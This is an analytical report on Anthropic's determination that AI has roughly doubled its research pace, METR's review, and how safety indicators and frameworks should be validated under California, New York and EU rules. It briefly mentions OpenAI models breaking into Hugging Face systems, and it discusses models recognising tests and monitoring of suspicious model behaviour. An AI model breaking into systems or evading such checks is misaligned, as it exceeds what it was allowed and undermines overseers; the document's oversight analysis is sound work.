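Outsiders normally see a model's scores only when the company releases the model. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, and it dated each model from when it became available to most employees.

Including the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these models don't fit the view, which could be argued from public models alone, that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old rate.

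Two of the extra models may add little independent evidence about the trend. dprkay noticed that they shared dates with public models and scored within two points of them, and suspects that they were versions of those models.

### Is AI the cause?

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which is relevant to the policy's last condition.

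The interviewees gave different explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

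A share of 80% easily meets the policy's requirement that automation be a plausible and substantial cause, but it may mean that progress at twice the old rate doesn't count as a doubling. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI has made it only 1.67 times as fast as it would have been. If the policy's "rate we'd expect" means the rate that year without AI, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate, at the same 80% share, to count as a doubling. If it means a continuation of the old trend, twice the old rate is enough. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its determination, so outsiders don't know which meaning it used.

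Employees gave a much larger figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they reported on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Taken literally and put through the formulas above, a 12-fold speedup would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate of 2. Cotra notes that the 12-fold figure is surprisingly close to the tenfold uplift that METR's estimate seems to require.

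However, the agreement does not strongly support METR's result. The method is even more casual than the survey METR criticized in February, and the same formulas would turn any answer between 4 and 19 into an overall pace of between about 1.6 and 3, so staff could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still appear to confirm the result.

### Could it be a one-time change?

Some sceptics suspect that Anthropic had a single burst of progress which AI didn't cause and which will not build on itself. There are two versions of this idea, which would look different later. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and have just risen by 30:

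| Explanation | Rise this year | Rise next year | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually large model | 30 | 15 | No |
| A better training method with lasting benefits | 30 | 30 | No, because automation is not the cause |
| AI speeding up research | 30 | More than 30 | Yes |

One year of scores can't distinguish them. A second year could, but by then the warning would be a year old.

The case for a large model starts with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic estimated in the spring had scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress. The later Opus 4.7 was about one point above the same trend. Todd suggested that the jump might be a fluke or reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large, and a company can't repeat an increase of that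 size in every generation.

dprkay tested this by redrawing METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new trend afterwards. The data fitted well, but the new trend was still 1.63 times as steep as the old one. A jump therefore seems to explain part of the acceleration and not all of it. dprkay's own guess is that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

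The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that a better training method could explain the speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary index had begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from this training a year later.

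This is the strongest objection to the determination, because it explains the timing and size of the change without assuming any automation. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about whether AI had become the main cause by October 2026. METR thinks it had, but most of its reasons are redacted.

### Who thinks the threshold has been crossed?

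Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed the threshold before announcing that it had. Mowshowitz also accepts that progress has roughly doubled, and was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Most of the METR team judged that progress was likely about twice as fast. The team also stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

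Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but considered them necessary because the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

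That is a real drawback, since a faster race is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to guard against. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

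Anthropic also withdrew one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities.

### What followed the determination

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements. In version 3.4 of the policy, the plans for this threshold are:

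- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies
- internal testing that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than outside bounty hunters do
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

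Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, saying that a developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally, but it does promise to delay development if necessary when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

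The policy calls a model highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses this threshold. The November determination concerned future models and the company's overall pace, so it is unclear whether any existing model now counts as highly capable. The answer affects when the promise to delay applies and when outside review becomes mandatory. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

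On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

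The announcement came 20 days after the determination, but that doesn't show that the determination caused the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei had already urged the industry to slow down, out of concern that AI was doing more and more of the work on its own successors. The same worry could have led to both decisions. An internal record would be evidence that the threshold mattered if it showed that Anthropic delayed training in response to the threshold, or would have started on time without it.

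### Hit, late hit or undecided?

If the outcome is a doubling in the pace of progress, the verdict depends on which account of the acceleration is right:

| What happened | Verdict on the November alarm |
|---|---|
| The pace had already doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI | Late hit |
| The pace will double only with future models | Hit, with an unknown lead time |
| The acceleration was temporary, or came mainly from other causes | False alarm |

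The most likely verdict is "late hit". METR's central estimate is that progress over the previous year was already about twice as fast as before, and it's plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. If so, the alarm came up to 118 days late, or longer if the crossing was earlier still. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. The case should be recorded as provisional because of the wide range of estimates and nostalgebraist's objection.

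Anthropic might have had warning in time if it had set an alarm level below the threshold. If that level had been 1.5 times the normal pace, the private estimate of just under 2 times would have triggered the alarm by August. The main drawback would have been a greater risk of responding to a temporary speedup, which is tolerable if the first response is to measure more carefully and start work on security.

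The answer is different if the outcome is a catastrophe, or progress too fast for people to control. METR judged the risk from the July models to be low, so the warning may well have come before that kind of danger. Whether it came early enough depends on how soon Anthropic can finish the security and monitoring work on its list, and it has not published a date for completing all of it.

The next few generations of models should help settle the question. A return to the old rate would suggest a one-time jump, and a steady rate at the new level would support nostalgebraist's explanation. Further acceleration without a matching increase in staff or computing power would point to AI as the cause. Anthropic's policy requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic could use it to publish the forecast behind its determination, so that others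 can compare the forecast with what happens.

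## What should be shown before an indicator triggers safety measures?

Anthropic weighed evidence to conclude that it had met its AI research threshold, and no published score would have required it to decide sooner. People who study safety frameworks disagree about whether developers should bind themselves to fixed numbers. The answer depends largely on how good the indicator is and what the developer must do when it is triggered.

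### Fixed triggers and argued judgement

A threshold fixed in advance limits how a company can respond to an awkward result. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Outsiders could notice the change only because xAI had published the numbers, and they still can't tell why xAI removed them. It may have had a good reason, such as poor tests.

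Requirements set in advance can also lead developers to build safeguards. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, because the policy required such safeguards before it could release more capable models.

Anthropic moved away from preset levels in February 2026, after finding them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its main example was biology, where its models had come to pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

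According to GovAI, another of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

That is a good argument against triggers that require burdensome responses, but it applies to reasoned judgements as well as to numbers. A company that writes a risk report has the same incentive to conclude that the risk is low, and more room to do so than a company that has to explain a score. With a fixed score, a company is tempted to choose a lenient test or to make little effort to draw out the model's full ability. Making the first response less burdensome reduces the incentive in both cases. Under the new policy, meeting the AI research threshold mainly commits Anthropic to goals it has already published. This may have made the November announcement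 easier, but it also means that meeting the threshold changes less.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, mainly because it dropped the company's commitment to pause. They came to think an honest policy was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

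*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises five frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Collman, Rogero and Brewer add missing words to the companies' sentences. Google DeepMind's safeguards for models that "pose risks", for instance, become safeguards for models that "we assess to pose risks". They argue that test results are only lower bounds on ability, and that none of the five frameworks adequately allowed for dangerous models that the tests would miss. They want companies to publish probabilities, even if the first ones are guesses.

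Part of this criticism is out of date, since OpenAI now treats test results as lower bounds, but the call for probabilities still applies. A guessed probability has at least one advantage over a guessed alarm level, because other people can check it later. Suppose a developer says there is a 5% chance that a model scoring below its alarm level is over the capability threshold. If thorough tests of 20 such models find four that are over the threshold, the estimate was probably too low. If the true rate were 5%, four or more would turn up less than 2% of the time.

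Developers seem unlikely to accept fully automatic triggers. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically withholding a model that had not passed independent safety tests, according to a Taiwanese news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. Their position is defensible if the tests are unproven.

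A more realistic rule would use the score to decide whether the company must respond and publish its reasons, and let experts decide how to respond. Experts should be free to raise an alarm that the score missed, but should need new evidence to cancel one. For example, if a model scores 63 when the alarm level is 60, and staff suspect that the tasks were in its training data, they would have to show that it scores below 60 on new tasks of the same difficulty before cancelling the alarm. This would hold the company to its commitment without assuming that the danger begins at exactly 60.

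### Acting on an indicator that nobody has validated

Few AI indicators would pass a strict validation today. A developer that ignored them all until they passed would have no early warning, so the practical question is which steps a weakly validated indicator should be allowed to trigger.

Under the cost-loss rule, how much evidence a step requires depends on its cost relative to the loss it would prevent. Suppose an unvalidated indicator rises, and experts put the chance of a catastrophe at anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. A step that costs 0.05% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking anywhere in that range. A step that costs 2% is worth taking only if the true chance is above 2%, so better evidence could change the decision. The table gives suggested evidence requirements for each kind of step.

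| Step | Main cost if the alarm is false | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Test more often and consult outside experts | Staff time | A plausible reason to think that the indicator rises with the danger |
| Tighten security and start building safeguards | Money and slower work | The indicator has risen with ability across several models |
| Restrict users or delay a release | Blocked legitimate work and lost sales | A direct test that finds the danger or can't rule it out |
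| Pause training | Months of progress, and perhaps a lead over less careful rivals | Several kinds of evidence that outsiders have checked |

This leniency should apply only to raising an alarm. A low reading on an unvalidated test is not a good reason to leave safeguards off, because nobody knows how often the test misses a dangerous model.

The main objection is that a developer could put off the burdensome steps indefinitely, as with graded alarms. If a decisive trial takes six months and a new model comes out every three, each result will be for a model that is two generations old, and the developer can order another trial.

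A deadline with a default would prevent this. For example, the developer could agree that if it hasn't ruled out the threshold within 90 days of an alarm, it will restrict access until it has. An inconclusive trial would then lead to stronger safeguards, so the developer would have a reason to run a good trial. A poor indicator could still lead to costly measures, but only after the developer had had time to show that the alarm was false.

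The default is harder to justify when the costly step is a pause in training. The GovAI paper accepts Anthropic's argument about rivals that don't pause. A regulator could remove much of the disadvantage of acting first by applying the same deadline to every company.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No regulator yet requires developers to show that an indicator is valid before it triggers safety measures. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central part of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose their own capability thresholds and do their own testing. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses those thresholds and how it uses third parties. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results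 and the extent to which third parties were involved.

New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is nearly identical to California's law on these points. However, it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each item, while California requires only a description of their approach. This could give New York more grounds to object to a vague threshold.

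Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, goes further than either state law. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, to leave a safety margin, and to estimate when their models will reach the next tier. Their tests should be valid and reproducible, and independent evaluators should also test the models, with some exceptions. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about its risks.

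| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers with a safety margin | Company sets its own and describes its approach | Company sets its own and describes them in detail |
| Validity of tests | Tests should be valid and reproducible | No standard | No standard |
| Outside assessment | Expected, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses third parties | Company describes how it uses third parties |
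| Status in December 2026 | EU can enforce the underlying AI Act since 2 August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU also has the strongest powers. Since August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

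A company could comply with SB 53 while relying on a useless indicator if it described the indicator honestly and did what its framework promised. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that tested its indicator and hid a bad result would be more likely to break this rule than one that never tested it. Requiring companies to validate their indicators would remove this advantage of not testing.

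In 2025, a California State Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 require developers to publicly disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they did about it. The final section does not explicitly require this, though the required summaries may reveal the same information.

California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends state-set standards, compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has not enacted these recommendations. Two new laws already deal with AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). One creates a voluntary scheme for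 approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other sets up a register of auditors from 2029.

People disagree about how much lawmakers should prescribe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that lawmakers should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without outside verification the state may catch only fairly blatant violations. A law could address both concerns by requiring companies to validate their indicators and show the results to an outside party, without specifying which indicators or thresholds to use.

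### How graders scored the companies' frameworks

The state laws leave so much to the companies that a lot depends on what their frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, grades 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, quoted the passages behind each score, and gave vague promises such as "we may consider" lower marks than firm ones. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

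Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by copying one another. The results on indicators and the safeguards attached to them were particularly weak:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Describes its risk thresholds in words | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) | Google DeepMind scored 25% |
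| Says how often it will test | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Tracks outside changes, such as attackers' abilities | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Justifies why its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 6 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Sets measurable standards for safeguards against misuse | 10% | No company scored higher |

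Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. OpenAI stood out for using a fivefold speed-up in AI research as the lagging indicator in its framework.

The graders scored written commitments and did not assess how well they work. A company could therefore earn a high mark for a precise threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also depend on the criteria chosen. SaferAI put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things such as safety research. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest, as it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The grades also predate Anthropic's change to argued risk reports.

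### What an outside reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a company's conclusion can check whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the indicator works. To check that, the reviewer first needs the rule the company set before the test, including the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, the level that triggers an alarm and what counts as a correct one. Otherwise the company could run several versions of the test and report only the most favorable result.

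The reviewer also needs every past reading, including those for unreleased models, because a company could otherwise report its correct alarms and omit the false ones. Counting the misses requires thorough tests of some models that set off no alarm.

Dated forecasts show whether the company could predict the next model's score or only explain it afterwards. Raw data, such as records of what the model did in each task, let the reviewer regrade a sample and check for broken tasks or signs that the model recognised the test.

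Developers have real reasons to keep some of this secret. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting its Risk Reports. Publishing questions that test knowledge of biological weapons could help an attacker and would let future models learn the answers.

None of this justifies hiding the whole record. The date of an alarm, the score and the later finding usually reveal little about how to build a weapon or train a model. If a score would reveal too much, the company could give the reviewer everything and publish only the verdict. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of its alarm rule, a short code calculated from the text. When the company releases the rule later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is unchanged.

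California and New York let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation but doesn't give reviewers access to it in time to affect the decision.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review, in which the reviewer must judge whether any redactions materially change a report's conclusions. But GovAI notes that this review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself decides that it has significantly redacted the report. METR's review of Anthropic's progress showed that readers may still have to take much on trust. All 12 frameworks that SaferAI graded also scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

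Government reviewers would depend less on a company's goodwill, provided they had enough staff and knew what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. New York is creating a centre at Binghamton University to help its regulator review safety frameworks, and plans to involve more than 80 researchers.

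### A minimum validation file

A developer could keep the evidence for each indicator in one short file and give it to reviewers before relying on the indicator. The table marks an item "existing" if SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require it, "partly" if those laws or the EU Code cover some of it, and "inferred" if it comes from the practice of other fields or from the problems described above and no AI rule considered here explicitly requires it.

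| Item | What the file should contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The outcome of concern and the capability threshold | Existing |
| Alarm rule | The test, its conditions, the alarm level and the definition of a hit, all dated before use | Inferred |
| Validity | Results on new tasks, expert tests and any anchor measurements | Partly: EU Code |
| Track record | Every reading, alarm, false alarm and known miss, with ranges of uncertainty | Inferred |
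| Hindcast | Results on models that the developer did not use to set the alarm level | Inferred |
| Margin | The testing interval, the time safeguards take and the assumed rate of progress | Partly: EU Code requires a safety margin |
| Response | What each alarm starts, who decides and what happens if the evidence is late | Partly: state laws require a description of safeguards but no deadline |
| Forecast | When the developer expects the next alarm, with a probability | Partly: EU Code requires estimated dates |
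| Outside check | Who reviewed the file, what they saw and what the public version omits | Partly: state laws require summaries of outside involvement and reasons for redactions |
| Changes | Every change to the rule, with reasons, and an expiry date | Partly: state laws require reasons for major changes to a framework within 30 days |

A new indicator's file will have many blank entries. A developer can still use the indicator, but the gaps should limit what it is used for. A threshold, a dated alarm rule and a planned response could reasonably be enough for an indicator to trigger more testing. Before a developer cites a low reading as a reason to leave expensive safeguards off, the file should also contain evidence of validity, a record of misses and an outside check.

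OpenAI could already fill in several entries for its cybersecurity tests, because for Astra it has a dated warning, test results and a later finding by experts. It would have to leave the miss rate blank until somebody had thoroughly tested enough models that did not trigger a warning.
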